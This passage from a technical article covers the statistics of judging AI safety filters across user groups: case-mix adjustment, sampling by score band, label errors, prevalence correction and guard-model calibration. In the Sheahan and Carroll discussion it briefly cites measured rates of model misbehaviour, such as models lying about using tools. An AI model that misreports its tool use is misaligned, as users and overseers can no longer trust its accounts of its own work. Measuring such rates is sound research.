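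| Halfway between them (21%) | 4.6% | 6.7% | 2.1 points |
| Specialists' mix (40%) | 8.3% | 12.3% | 4.0 points |

Before standardisation, the gap is 11.4 points. With the specialists' mix as the standard, 7.4 of those points come from the difference in mix and 4.0 from the higher error rate on specialists' borderline requests. With the general users' mix, only 0.2 points come from the higher error rate, because borderline requests have little weight in that mix. The specialists' mix is better for judging how the filter serves specialists, since it reflects the requests they make.

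Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) use a similar method in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. They reweight the whole population to match one group's mix of cases, then compare the model's performance on the reweighted population with its performance on the group. Each case's weight is proportional to the probability that a case like it belongs to the group, so the method can handle many characteristics at once.

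Regression is another way to adjust for several characteristics at once. In Elie and Coste's data, the smear test had a specificity of 91% for women of European origin and 81% for other women. Origin dropped out of the regression once they accounted for age, setting and infection with human papillomavirus, the virus that causes cervical cancer. But only 158 of the women were not of European origin, so the study could easily have missed a modest remaining difference.

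### Whether adjustment explains a disparity or hides it

Adjusting for case mix fully explains a gap only if, within each stratum, a request's group gives no further information about its score or whether it is harmful. Pfohl and colleagues work out when to expect this for models that don't use the group as an input. If the groups send different requests, but a given request is equally likely to be harmful whoever sends it, adjusting for the content of requests is enough. If the groups differ only in prevalence, so that harmful requests are alike in both groups and so are harmless ones, comparing sensitivity and the false positive rate separately is enough, as with filters X and Y.

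If the same text is more likely to be harmful when it comes from one group than from another, as can happen in cybersecurity, neither adjustment is generally enough. Pfohl and colleagues used US census data to compare models' performance across racial and ethnic groups. Adjusting for people's characteristics explained more of the differences for a model that predicted income than for one that predicted public health insurance.

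The argument for adjusting is that overall rates can lead developers to focus on the wrong group. Suppose the filter blocked 60% of general users' borderline requests and 20% of specialists'. General users' overall false positive rate would be 1.7%, compared with 8.3% for specialists, because general users send so few borderline requests. A developer who looked only at the overall rates would try to fix the filter for specialists and miss that it blocks general users' borderline requests three times as often.

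The argument against relying on adjusted rates is that users experience the unadjusted ones. In the example where the filter treats both groups alike, a specialist who sends 100 harmless requests gets about eight wrong blocks, compared with about one for a general user. An adjusted gap of zero doesn't make those blocks less disruptive, and the developer may still be able to reduce them. Cutting the false positive rate on borderline requests from 20% to 5% would lower specialists' overall rate from 8.3% to 2.3% and general users' from 0.9% to 0.6%. The gap would shrink from 7.4 to 1.7 percentage points even if nobody's requests changed.

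Adjustment can also hide a badly trained filter. If the training data contained few examples of the requests typical of specialists, the filter may do badly on those requests whoever sends them. The adjusted comparison would then show no gap, even though better training data would help specialists most. Pfohl and colleagues warn that even an arbitrarily poor model can pass such a comparison. The risk is greatest when the groups' requests barely overlap, because most strata then contain only one group, which leaves nothing to compare. Fable 5's first classifier blocked most biology questions regardless of who asked them, so adjusting for topic would also have hidden the burden on biologists.

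Pfohl and colleagues recommend reporting both adjusted and unadjusted results for each group. This is better than choosing one, because the unadjusted rates show who is affected by the errors and the adjusted rates help explain why. Whether a gap is fair depends on the fairness criterion.

The choice of what to adjust for also needs a justification. Adjusting for how close a request comes to breaking the policy is reasonable, because a filter can be expected to make more mistakes on borderline requests. But if the aim is to find out whether the filter is biased, adjusting for dialect would hide the bias, because a filter that flags harmless requests more often in one dialect would show no gap between groups within each dialect. Reclaimed slurs are a harder case. Leaving them out shows that much of GLM's gap came from the choice of test sentences, but people who use those words about themselves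 would still have their harmless posts flagged.

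## Measuring prevalence and errors when harm is rare

Comparing error rates between groups, with or without adjusting for case mix, requires labelled requests from each group. When harm is rare, a random sample of traffic will contain very few harmful requests. Among 10,000 random requests from general users, about five are harmful, and filter X would catch about four of them. If it caught exactly four of five, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from 28% to 99%, too wide to distinguish a poor filter from a nearly perfect one.

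The same sample measures the false positive rate much more precisely, because it contains about 9,995 harmless requests. Filter X would wrongly flag about ten of them, giving an interval from 0.05% to 0.18%.

For a share p measured on n requests, the interval is roughly:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Measuring a sensitivity of 80% to within five percentage points takes about 250 harmful requests. A random sample would need about 500,000 requests from general users to include that many, but only about 5,000 from specialists.

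The formula fails when a test finds no errors, because it then gives an interval of zero width. The rule of three covers this case. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A filter that raises no false alarms on 3,000 harmless requests therefore probably has a false positive rate below 0.1%. This does not prove that it beats filter X, which would have a 5% chance of the same result. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.01% would take 30,000 harmless requests with no false alarms.

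The rule also gives the smallest rate that a sample is likely to detect. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used about 100,000 conversations, which gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a behaviour that occurs in 0.003% of conversations. The rule assumes independent requests, so 3,000 requests from a few dozen users give a weaker bound.

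### Sampling by score band

A better plan uses the filter's own scores to decide where to look for harm, then corrects for having looked there:

1. Record the score of every request in each group, including those that passed.
2. Within each group, divide the requests into bands by score.
3. Draw a random sample from each band, taking a large share of the high scores and a small share of the low ones.
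4. Have people label the samples without seeing the scores.
5. Give each labelled request a weight equal to the number of requests in its band divided by the number labelled there.

Here is how the plan might turn out for filter X and a million requests from general users. The high band contains everything X flags.

| Score band | Requests | Labelled | Weight | Harmful found | Harmful, estimated |
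|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1 | 400 | 400 |
| Middle | 18,600 | 3,720 | 5 | 16 | 80 |
| Low | 980,000 | 4,900 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 10,020 | | 416 | 480 |

The estimated prevalence is 0.048% and the estimated sensitivity is 400/480, or 83%, close to the true values of 0.05% and 80%. Without the weights, the estimated prevalence would be 4.2% and the estimated sensitivity 96%.

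The low band is the weakest part of the sensitivity estimate. If the band contains 20 harmful requests, a sample of 4,900 has about a one in ten chance of including any of them. One harmful request in the sample would count as 200, and the estimated sensitivity would drop from 83% to 59%. By the rule of three, finding none is compatible with as many as 600 harmful requests in the band, which would put sensitivity at 37%.

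For a confidence interval, the standard error of the estimated number of harmful requests is:

√(sum over bands of N² × p(1 − p)/n × (1 − n/N))

Here N is the number of requests in the band, n the number labelled and p the share that are harmful. With the true shares, the standard error is 66, compared with 222 for a random sample of the same size. A random sample would need about 100,000 labels to reach a standard error of 66. But if an analyst used the observed share of zero for the low band, the formula would give a standard error of 18, which is far too small. Reporting the rule-of-three bound for that band separately represents the uncertainty more accurately.

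Labeling more requests in the low band lowers the bound slowly. Reducing it from 600 harmful requests to 50 would take about 59,000 labels. Running a second filter with different weaknesses over the low band and labeling a large share of the requests it flags is usually more efficient. Requests that both filters classify as harmless still need some labels.

Pinterest uses a continuous version of this plan to measure how many views go to content that breaks its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026), an item's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score plus a small constant. The constant keeps low-scoring items in the sample. Each item is then weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection. In production, this sampling found 6 to 11 times as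 many violations per label as sampling by views alone.

Relying too heavily on the score when sampling makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation in which 0.5% of items broke the rules, using the score narrowed the confidence interval by 46%, and squaring the score narrowed it by about another 15%. Raising the score to the fourth power made the weights so unequal that the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. A bad score also reduces precision, but it doesn't bias the estimate. Making the score less informative widened the interval by up to 63%, while the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average.

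Pinterest draws one sample for the whole platform, then divides it by attributes such as country and surface. Separate samples are safer for comparing a large group with a small one, because a single sample may include very few requests from the small group.

### Labelling only what the filter flagged

An operator whose staff review every flag already has labels for the high band. Those labels give X's precision among general users (29%) but not its sensitivity, because nobody reviewed the harmful requests it missed. Precision would be the same whether X had missed 100 harmful requests or 10,000.

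Medical researchers call the resulting distortion verification bias. Doctors usually send a man for a prostate biopsy only if his blood test is above a threshold, so they seldom learn which men below it have cancer. Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates it with 500 invented patients who have a scan for cancer.

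| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Cancer found | Cancer, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among biopsied patients, the scan's sensitivity is 50/55, or 91%, and its specificity is 35/60, or 58%. The correction assumes that, for each scan result, cancer is as common in patients without a biopsy as in those with one. Corrected sensitivity is 67/117, or 57%, and corrected specificity is 91%. The uncorrected figures made the scan look sensitive but not very specific, when it was actually specific but not very sensitive. The correction is the same calculation as weighting by score band, with two bands.

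The correction is also fragile for the same reason. The corrected sensitivity would be 77% if the 40 biopsies after a normal scan had found two cancers, 87% if they had found one, and 100% if they had found none. Cronin and Vickers also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which 10% had the definitive test. The corrected AUC averaged close to the true value of 0.75, but in individual runs it typically fell anywhere between 0.58 and 0.86. That is about as imprecise as an estimate from a study of 100 people who all have the definitive test.

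The correction also requires that only the test result affects who gets checked. An operator who labels passed requests only when someone complains, or when an account is already under investigation, breaks this condition. Having experts label the flagged requests and a cheap model label everything else causes another problem. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that a similar practice, checking positive results with a better reference test than negative ones, inflates both sensitivity and specificity.

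When harm is rare, you can estimate the false positive rate without labeling the requests the classifier passes. Nearly all traffic is harmless, so dividing the number of wrong flags by the total number of requests gives almost exactly the false positive rate. For X, that is about 1,000 wrong flags in a million requests, or 0.1%.

People can also compare two filters on one group by labeling everything that either filter flags. If X catches 400 harmful requests and Y catches 475, Y is about 19% more sensitive than X, because the total number of harmful requests, though unknown, is the same for both. The labels also show how many more false alarms Y raises. This method can't compare one filter's sensitivity between two groups, because the unknown totals differ. For estimating each filter's own sensitivity, *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a version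 of the Begg and Greenes correction for three screening tests given to the same people.

### How label errors swamp rare harm

All of this assumes that the labels are right. If a labeller has sensitivity r and false positive rate f, the share of requests it labels harmful is:

measured prevalence = r × prevalence + f × (1 − prevalence)

When harm is rare, the second term can be larger than the first. Dobi and colleagues point out that at a prevalence of 0.1%, a labeller with a false positive rate of 0.1% produces about as many false positives as true positives.

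Suppose a language model with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% labels a million requests from each group in the running example, and its errors are independent of filter X's.

| | General users | Specialist users |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 500 | 50,000 |
| Labelled harmful | 1,450 | 45,950 |
| Of these, truly harmful | 450 | 45,000 |
| Filter X's apparent sensitivity | 25% | 78% |

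The specialists' prevalence appears to be 32 times that of general users, when it is really 100 times. The error in measured sensitivity is worse. Among general users, about 1,000 harmless requests are labelled harmful. X correctly lets nearly all of them through, but because of the labels they count as misses. X's true sensitivity is 80% in both groups, yet its measured sensitivity is three times as high among specialists. Measured sensitivity is independent of prevalence only when the labels are perfect.

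Errors that the labeller shares with the filter have the opposite effect and make sensitivity look too high. If both are language models that misclassify the same disguised requests as harmless, those requests don't count as misses.

Weighting magnifies these mistakes. In the sampling plan above, the same labeller would wrongly label about five of the 4,900 requests from the low band as harmful. Each has a weight of 200, so these five errors would add 1,000 harmful requests to the estimate, twice as many as exist among general users. Experts should therefore recheck every harmful label in the low band, which here means reading about five requests.

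Pinterest takes similar precautions. It tunes its labelling prompts to keep false positives low while maintaining a minimum recall. When measured prevalence jumps, experts recheck the items that contributed most before anyone accepts the change as real. The false positives they find are usually borderline content.

Expert labels are also imperfect. When OpenAI had clinicians rate ChatGPT's responses to people in distress, the clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. Labelling a request as harmful is a different task, but borderline requests probably cause similar disagreement.

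A labeller's errors may also differ between the groups. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) found that language models labelling online conversations made errors that varied with the structure of the conversation, which made it seem that addressing someone as "you" led to escalation. The models' labels agreed well with human labels despite this problem, and correcting for the measured error rates didn't fix it. The paper recommends checking the labeller against people on a sample stratified by the variable being studied. When comparing user groups, that means measuring the labeller's error rates separately in each group.

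### Correcting a measured prevalence

If the error rates are known, the formula for measured prevalence can be turned round. Rogan and Gladen published the result in 1978:

prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

The correction also works for filters, with the flag rate as the measured prevalence. Among general users, filter Y flags 1.047% of requests. Its sensitivity is 95% and its false positive rate is 1%, so the corrected prevalence is (1.047% − 1%) / (95% − 1%) = 0.05%, which matches the true prevalence.

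Now suppose the developer has measured Y's false positive rate as 1.1%. The flag rate is still 1.047%, so the corrected prevalence estimate is (1.047 − 1.1) / (95 − 1.1), or −0.06%.

| Measured false positive rate of Y | Corrected prevalence, general users | Corrected prevalence, specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 0.16% | 5.1% |
| 1.0% | 0.05% | 5.0% |
| 1.1% | −0.06% | 4.9% |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the measured false positive rate barely changes the prevalence estimate for specialists, but it can triple the estimate for general users or make it negative. Such an error is easy to make even with 10,000 harmless test requests, which give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8% to 1.2% for a rate of 1%. Estimating general users' prevalence to within about a fifth of its true value would take nearly 4 million harmless requests.

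A negative estimate means that we can't distinguish the prevalence from zero using the filter's flags. Replacing the estimate with zero hides this. The confidence interval should show it by including the uncertainty in both error rates. A filter with fewer false alarms makes the estimate much less sensitive to errors in the false positive rate. With filter X, overestimating that rate by a tenth (0.11% instead of 0.1%) lowers the corrected prevalence only from 0.05% to 0.04%.

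Dobi and colleagues normally report prevalence without correcting for labelling errors, but suggest correcting it once the labeller's false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. They estimate the labeller's error rates on items drawn by the same sampling scheme as the prevalence sample, because a convenient test set may be easier or harder to label than real traffic.

### When a flag rate can stand in for a false positive rate

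Operators often report a flag rate where readers want a false positive rate, because the flag rate needs no labels. The two are related as follows:

flag rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

Filter X flags 0.14% of general users' requests and 4.1% of specialists' requests, but its error rates are the same for both groups. A reader who mistook these flag rates for false positive rates would conclude that the filter wrongly flags specialists' harmless requests about thirty times as often as general users'.

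For most of the systems compared in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026, the researchers set a classifier's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Three of these systems then flagged 0.036%, 0.038% and 0.073% of production traffic, and the final system flagged 0.05%. Flag rates in production therefore differed by up to a factor of two despite the matching on WildChat, although part of the difference may come from the traffic, since the systems protected different models.

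The paper defines the 0.05% as "the proportion of queries refused", which counts refusals of harmful queries too. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the same work, gives it as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", which would make it a false positive rate. If the system caught all harmful traffic, the false positive rate would be 0.04% if 0.01% of the traffic were harmful, and 0.01% if 0.04% were. This fourfold difference hardly matters to a user deciding whether the filter will be a nuisance, because both rates are tiny, but it matters when comparing the filter with another.

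On a test set known to contain only harmless requests, the flag rate equals the false positive rate because every flag is a false alarm. On real traffic, the two rates are close when most flags are wrong. Among general users, filter Y has a flag rate of 1.05% and a false positive rate of 1%. Filter X's flags are right more often, and its flag rate is 40% higher than its false positive rate.

When harm is rare, the flag rate also gives a useful upper bound on the false positive rate, which can't exceed the flag rate divided by the share of harmless requests. A low flag rate therefore shows that a filter seldom flags harmless requests, although a high one doesn't show that it flags them often.

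Labelling a few hundred flags removes most of the uncertainty:

false positive rate = flag rate × (1 − precision) / (1 − prevalence)

Labelling 300 of X's flags among general users is enough to estimate its precision to within about five percentage points and its false positive rate to within about 7% of the true value. Among specialists, only about seven of 300 flags would be wrong, so the estimated false positive rate could easily be off by a factor of two.

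Using a flag rate to set thresholds is riskier than using it to describe them. A target of 0.1% is reasonable if harm is much rarer than that. But if 5% of a specialist product's requests are harmful and a developer sets the threshold to flag 0.1% of its traffic, the filter can catch at most 2% of the harmful requests, even though the flag rate would look excellent.

### Published prevalence figures

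Few companies publish how common any kind of harm is in their traffic. OpenAI's October 2025 figures for ChatGPT are among the most specific, but they cover signs of distress rather than harmful requests.

| Sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

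The shares of users are three to seven times the shares of messages, partly because one message in a week is enough for a user to count. The definitions also differ in the suicide row, where the user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

OpenAI describes these figures as initial estimates and warns that small differences in measurement can change them significantly. If a detector for psychosis or mania wrongly flagged just 0.01% of messages without signs of either, about half of its detections would be false. OpenAI gives no error rates or confidence intervals for the figures, so they are best read as orders of magnitude.

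Anthropic uses "disempowerment" to mean that an AI system's influence on someone's beliefs, values or actions undermines their own judgment. In January 2026, it reported that about 0.01% to 0.1% of 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations had the potential for severe disempowerment, depending on the subject. *Who's in Charge?*, the research paper on the same data, reports substantially higher rates in personal domains such as relationships and lifestyle.

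With that much data, chance adds little error. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 across the whole dataset would mean about 150 conversations, enough to estimate the rate to within about 16%. Errors in classifying the conversations could easily be larger.

Outsiders without access to private traffic often use WildChat, and Sheahan and Carroll provide some evidence of how well it represents current use. They had five OpenAI models write new replies to WildChat conversations, used another model to count 19 kinds of undesirable behaviour, and used the resulting rates to predict those in production. The predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate 95% of the time. For the six behaviours most relevant to agents, such as lying about using tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. These are rates of model behaviour, so comparing them tests only indirectly whether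 WildChat users make the same requests as other users.

A sample of ordinary conversations still estimates rates better than a sample of difficult ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that replaying production conversations with a new model predicted its rates of misbehaviour better than using production data selected to be adversarial.

### Weighting benchmark failures by prevalence

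Safety benchmarks usually contain far more harmful prompts than real traffic does, and in different proportions. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them and proposed in January 2026 to weight a model's failures in each category by how common that category is in use:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

They illustrate this with refusal rates from the benchmark AIR 2024 and prevalences from WildChat. These are the results for Claude 3 Haiku, an older model. (The paper's main text swaps the results for violence and sexual content, but its appendix has them right.)

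| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence in WildChat | Failures per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

The model fails about nine times as often on sexual prompts as on self-harm prompts. After weighting by prevalence, the ratio is about a thousand, because sexual content is over a hundred times as common in WildChat as self-harm content. The same calculation gives filter X's misses in the running example, 100 per million among general users and 10,000 among specialists. It is useful because refusal rates alone don't show how often users will encounter a failure.

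Yu and colleagues describe the result as a demonstration and acknowledge that WildChat is a biased sample. The formula also assumes that a model fails as often on real requests in a category as on the benchmark's prompts, which would not hold if the two contained different mixes of cases. It doesn't count harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score of zero.

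The weights can change which model looks safer overall. On a simple average of the four categories, Claude 3 Opus refused 85% of harmful prompts and Llama 3 8B refused 83%. The order reverses when the weighted failures are added up, with about 20,000 per million queries for Opus and 13,700 for Llama. Nearly all of the difference comes from sexual content, where Llama refused more. On self-harm, Llama failed on 10% of prompts and Opus on 2.2%, but self-harm is so rare in WildChat that this adds only about 40 failures per million to Llama's total. Someone who considers a failure on self-harm far worse than one on sexual content could reasonably still prefer Opus. Yu and colleagues account for this with a second formula that also multiplies by the severity of each harm, but the severities have to come from outside the benchmark.

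## Checking that a score means the same in each group

A filter's score is calibrated within a group if it matches how often that group's requests with that score are harmful. For example, 80% of the group's requests scored 0.8 should be harmful. Reviewers depend on calibration when they use scores to decide what to read first, and so does any rule that blocks requests above a set probability of harm.

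A score can be calibrated for all traffic together but for neither group separately. Suppose a filter is calibrated on two million requests, half from general users and half from specialists, and gives the same kinds of request the same scores in both groups. Overall, half of the requests scored 0.5 are harmful, but the share is only 1.9% among general users and 67% among specialists.

Good calibration can matter more than a slightly better ranking. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of two models that predict cardiovascular disease, using data on two million UK patients. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUC than QRISK2-2011 (0.776 against 0.771), but it overestimated risk. At the traditional threshold of 20%, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the well-calibrated QRISK2-2011 would select 110.

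### Correcting a score for the base rate

Bayes' rule in odds form works for a score just as it does for a flag. Take a score s that is calibrated on a test set with prevalence π₀. Write LR(s) for the score's likelihood ratio. On the test set:

s / (1 − s) = LR(s) × π₀ / (1 − π₀)

In a population with prevalence π, the odds of harm at the same score are LR(s) × π / (1 − π). If LR(s) is the same in both places, we can solve the first equation for it and substitute:

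odds of harm in the population = s / (1 − s) × (1 − π₀) / π₀ × π / (1 − π)

When half the test set is harmful, the middle factor is 1. A score of 0.9 then means the odds that an item is harmful are 9 to 1 on the test set, 9 to 1,999 among general users and 9 to 19 among specialists.

| Score on a half-harmful test set | Chance of harm, general users | Chance of harm, specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05% | 5% |
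| 0.9 | 0.45% | 32% |
| 0.99 | 4.7% | 84% |
| 0.999 | 33% | 98% |
| 0.9995 | 50% | 99% |

If a team sorted both groups' requests into one queue by raw score, it would read a general user's request scored 0.99 before a specialist's request scored 0.9, even though the specialist's is about seven times as likely to be harmful.

The correction also magnifies small errors at the top of the scale. If 99% of the test-set requests scored 0.9995 are harmful, the chance of harm among general users is 4.7%, not the 50% that the corrected score gives. The original error is less than one percentage point, so it would be hard to notice in the test results.

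Some filters produce scores that suit this correction. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) presents LLaDA-Guard, which estimates how probable a text would be if it were unsafe and if it were safe. It turns the ratio of these estimates into a probability that the text is unsafe by assuming that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. A developer can replace that assumption with a group's own prevalence.

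### Reliability plots, intercept and slope

To draw a reliability plot, a tester sorts requests into bands by score and plots each band's average score against the share of its requests that are harmful. A calibrated filter's points lie on the diagonal, and points below the diagonal mean the scores are too high. The plot's appearance depends on how the tester chooses the bands, but a smoothed curve can be used instead. Van Calster and colleagues consider a reliability plot with confidence intervals, in either form, the key tool for judging calibration.

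When harm is rare, most of the data on an ordinary calibration plot falls in one corner. If the tester splits general users' traffic into ten equal-sized bands by score, the top band holds 100,000 requests per million. Even if it contains all 500 harmful requests, only 0.5% of the band is harmful. Narrower bands at the top of the scale, or log-odds axes, make the detail in that corner visible.

Two numbers summarise the plot. They come from fitting this line to labelled requests:

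log odds of harm = a + b × log odds of the score

The slope b should be 1. A lower slope means the scores are too extreme, and a higher one means they are not extreme enough. The intercept a, which the tester estimates separately with b fixed at 1, should be 0. A negative intercept means the scores are too high overall.

Correcting for the base rate only adds a constant to the log-odds, so a change in prevalence alone moves the intercept and leaves the slope at 1. Scores calibrated on a test set that is half harmful would have an intercept of −7.6 among general users and −2.9 among specialists. If the slope is far from 1, something besides prevalence has changed.

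In the data of Van Calster and colleagues, the ovarian tumour model ADNEX gave probabilities that were too low but had about the right spread. Its intercept was 0.81 and its slope 0.93, and there were 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted.

The 2019 paper cites a suggested minimum of 200 positive and 200 negative cases for a precise calibration curve. Finding 200 harmful requests among general users will usually require sampling by score band. With fewer cases, a tester can still estimate the calibration intercept and slope.

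### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

Papers on filters usually reduce calibration to the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between score and outcome:

ECE = sum over bands of (share of requests in the band × |average score − share harmful|)

Many studies use a variant that compares a model's confidence in its verdict with the share of its verdicts that are right.

When nearly all scores are close to zero, those scores get nearly all the weight in the ECE. Suppose filter X gives every request it flags a score of 0.99 and every other request 0.0001. Among general users, only 29% of the flagged requests are harmful, so the scores on flags are too high by about 70 percentage points. But flags are only 0.14% of traffic, so the ECE is just 0.1%. Among specialists, 98% of the flagged requests are harmful, so the scores on flags are almost right. The ECE is still ten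 times as high, at 1.0%, because about 1% of the passed requests are harmful and their scores imply only 0.01%. A reviewer who used the ECE to decide which group's flags to trust would choose the wrong group.

ECE is also biased upwards in small groups. Among 20 requests that each have a 30% chance of being harmful, the harmful share typically differs from 30% by about 8 points by chance. Among 100 requests, the typical difference is about 4 points. ECE averages the absolute sizes of these gaps, so they don't cancel out. A filter can also have an ECE of zero and still be useless, because giving every request a score equal to the prevalence does nothing to separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

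The Brier score, the average squared gap between score and outcome, penalises such a filter because it measures discrimination as well as calibration. If p is the share of requests with a given score s that are harmful, then:

Brier score = average of (s − p)² + average of p(1 − p)

The first term is zero for a calibrated filter. The second is small when the scores separate requests into groups that are almost all harmful or almost all harmless. Statisticians call the Brier score strictly proper because a filter gets its best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities.

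Brier scores still aren't comparable between groups with different prevalences. A filter that gives every general user's request a score of zero has a Brier score of 0.0005, which looks very good. Van Calster and colleagues describe a scaled version, which is 1 minus the ratio of the Brier score to the score from predicting the prevalence every time. The scaled version still depends on prevalence, as it does for filter X if the filter's scores are calibrated within each group.

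| Filter X | General users | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.0004 | 0.0108 |
| Scaled Brier score (higher is better) | 0.23 | 0.77 |

X has the same error rates for general users and specialists, but the raw score makes it look far better for general users and the scaled score makes it look far better for specialists. Both scores are useful for comparing two filters on the same group.

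### When the base-rate correction fails

The correction assumes label shift, meaning that harmful requests get similar scores in both groups, as do harmless ones, and only their proportions differ. Flores and colleagues think this holds in many clinical settings, where an illness produces the same signs whether it is common or rare.

The assumption can fail when groups send different kinds of harmful or harmless requests. Suppose specialists' harmless requests score around 0.9 eight times as often as the harmless prompts in the test set do. For specialists, the likelihood ratio of that score then falls from 9 to about 1.1, and the chance that a request with that score is harmful is 5.6% rather than 32%. Differences in wording alone might make the assumption fail, because *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that guard models' safety scores can change sharply between paraphrases, especially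 in smaller models.

The correction can also be unnecessary. Suppose harm is more prevalent among specialists only because they send more of one kind of request, which is harmful 90% of the time whoever sends it. If the filter scores that kind 0.9, the score is right for both groups, and lowering it to 0.32 would introduce an error.

A heart model in the 2019 paper shows how badly the base-rate correction can go wrong. Researchers developed the model on patients with chest pain, 31% of whom had obstructed coronary arteries, and others tested it in Innsbruck, where 44% did. Under label shift, the model's odds would have been too low, and multiplying them by 1.75 would have corrected them. Instead, the intercept was −1.04, so the odds were nearly three times too high, and the correction would have made them about five times too high. The slope was 0.63, so the predictions were also too extreme.

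A developer with labelled requests from both groups can test label shift directly. If it holds, the share of harmful requests above each score should be the same in both groups apart from chance, and so should the share of harmless requests. It is also worth applying the correction and then checking that the intercept is close to 0 and the slope close to 1.

An easier check doesn't require labeling general users' requests. Since 99.95% of those requests are harmless, their scores should be distributed much like those of harmless test prompts. If 1% of harmless test prompts score above 0.5 but 5% of general users' requests do, either the label shift assumption is wrong or harm is far more common than the developer thought. Passing this check doesn't show that general users' harmful requests score like harmful test prompts, because there are too few of them to noticeably affect the distribution.

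If the label shift assumption does not hold, the developer should recalibrate on labelled data from the group by fitting the line above and replacing each score with the fitted probability. If the labels were sampled by score band, the developer should apply their weights in this fit too. With few labels, re-estimating only the intercept is safer, as *External validation of a paediatric Smart triage model* did with data from two Kenyan hospitals. With many labels, the developer can fit both the slope and the intercept or retrain the model.

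Recalibration with a positive slope keeps a group's requests in the same order, so it can't improve discrimination. It can even lower accuracy and F1. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, both fell markedly at the 10% threshold, although every strictly proper score improved. The higher probabilities put more women above the threshold, which raised both sensitivity and the number of false alarms. Doctors using that threshold accept up to nine false alarms for each malignant tumour found, but accuracy and F1 don't take that preference into account.

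### Hospital deaths in the eICU data

Differences in prevalence and calibration can together reverse a comparison between groups. Flores and colleagues analysed predictions of hospital deaths from APACHE IV, a severity score, for patients in the public part of eICU, a database of intensive care patients. AUC and accuracy were both better for African American patients than for Caucasian patients, even though the predictions were less well calibrated for African American patients. A third metric, which averages performance over a range of death rates and penalises miscalibration, was better for Caucasian patients.

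To explain the disagreement, the researchers split the gap in accuracy into parts:

accuracy gap = effect of different death rates + effect of discrimination + effect of miscalibration

They first compared the groups at equal death rates, by reweighting the patients who died and those who survived and adjusting the predictions to match. They averaged the results over rates between the two groups' own. At equal rates, the predictions were consistently worse for African American patients, so the difference in death rates accounted for the whole of their advantage in accuracy. (The caption of the figure showing this split refers to AUC, but the split is of accuracy.)

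After perfect recalibration within each group, the predictions were better for African American patients, which fits the higher AUC in that group. Miscalibration alone therefore explains why the original predictions did worse for them at equal death rates.

The method is more persuasive than the finding, because only about 10% of patients died and about 10% were African American, so the comparison rests on few deaths. After Flores and colleagues added confidence intervals, they said they couldn't really conclude anything from the public data. In the full database, the effects were in the same direction but much smaller, and the researchers judged the quality of the predictions to be quite similar for the two groups.

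### How well guard models are calibrated

Safety filters built on language models, often called guard models, tend to be overconfident. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine of them on public benchmarks. For several, most verdicts had a confidence between 90% and 100%. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for responses (MD-Judge). A model that classified well could still be poorly calibrated. On prompts containing jailbreaks, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%.

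The results varied widely between benchmarks. Llama Guard's ECE was 9% on OpenAI's moderation set and 68% on prompts from HarmBench. HarmBench's prompts are all harmful, so the ECE there reflects only how a model judges harmful requests. Part of the variation must therefore come from differences in prevalence.

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, makes the effect of prevalence easier to see by also reporting ECE for harmful and harmless items separately. The benchmark has about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. These are four of the general-purpose models that Hu tested as moderators:

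| Model | ECE, all items | ECE, harmful items | ECE, harmless items |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 | 0.310 | 0.063 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.168 | 0.073 | 0.264 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.195 | 0.250 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.368 | 0.030 | 0.730 |

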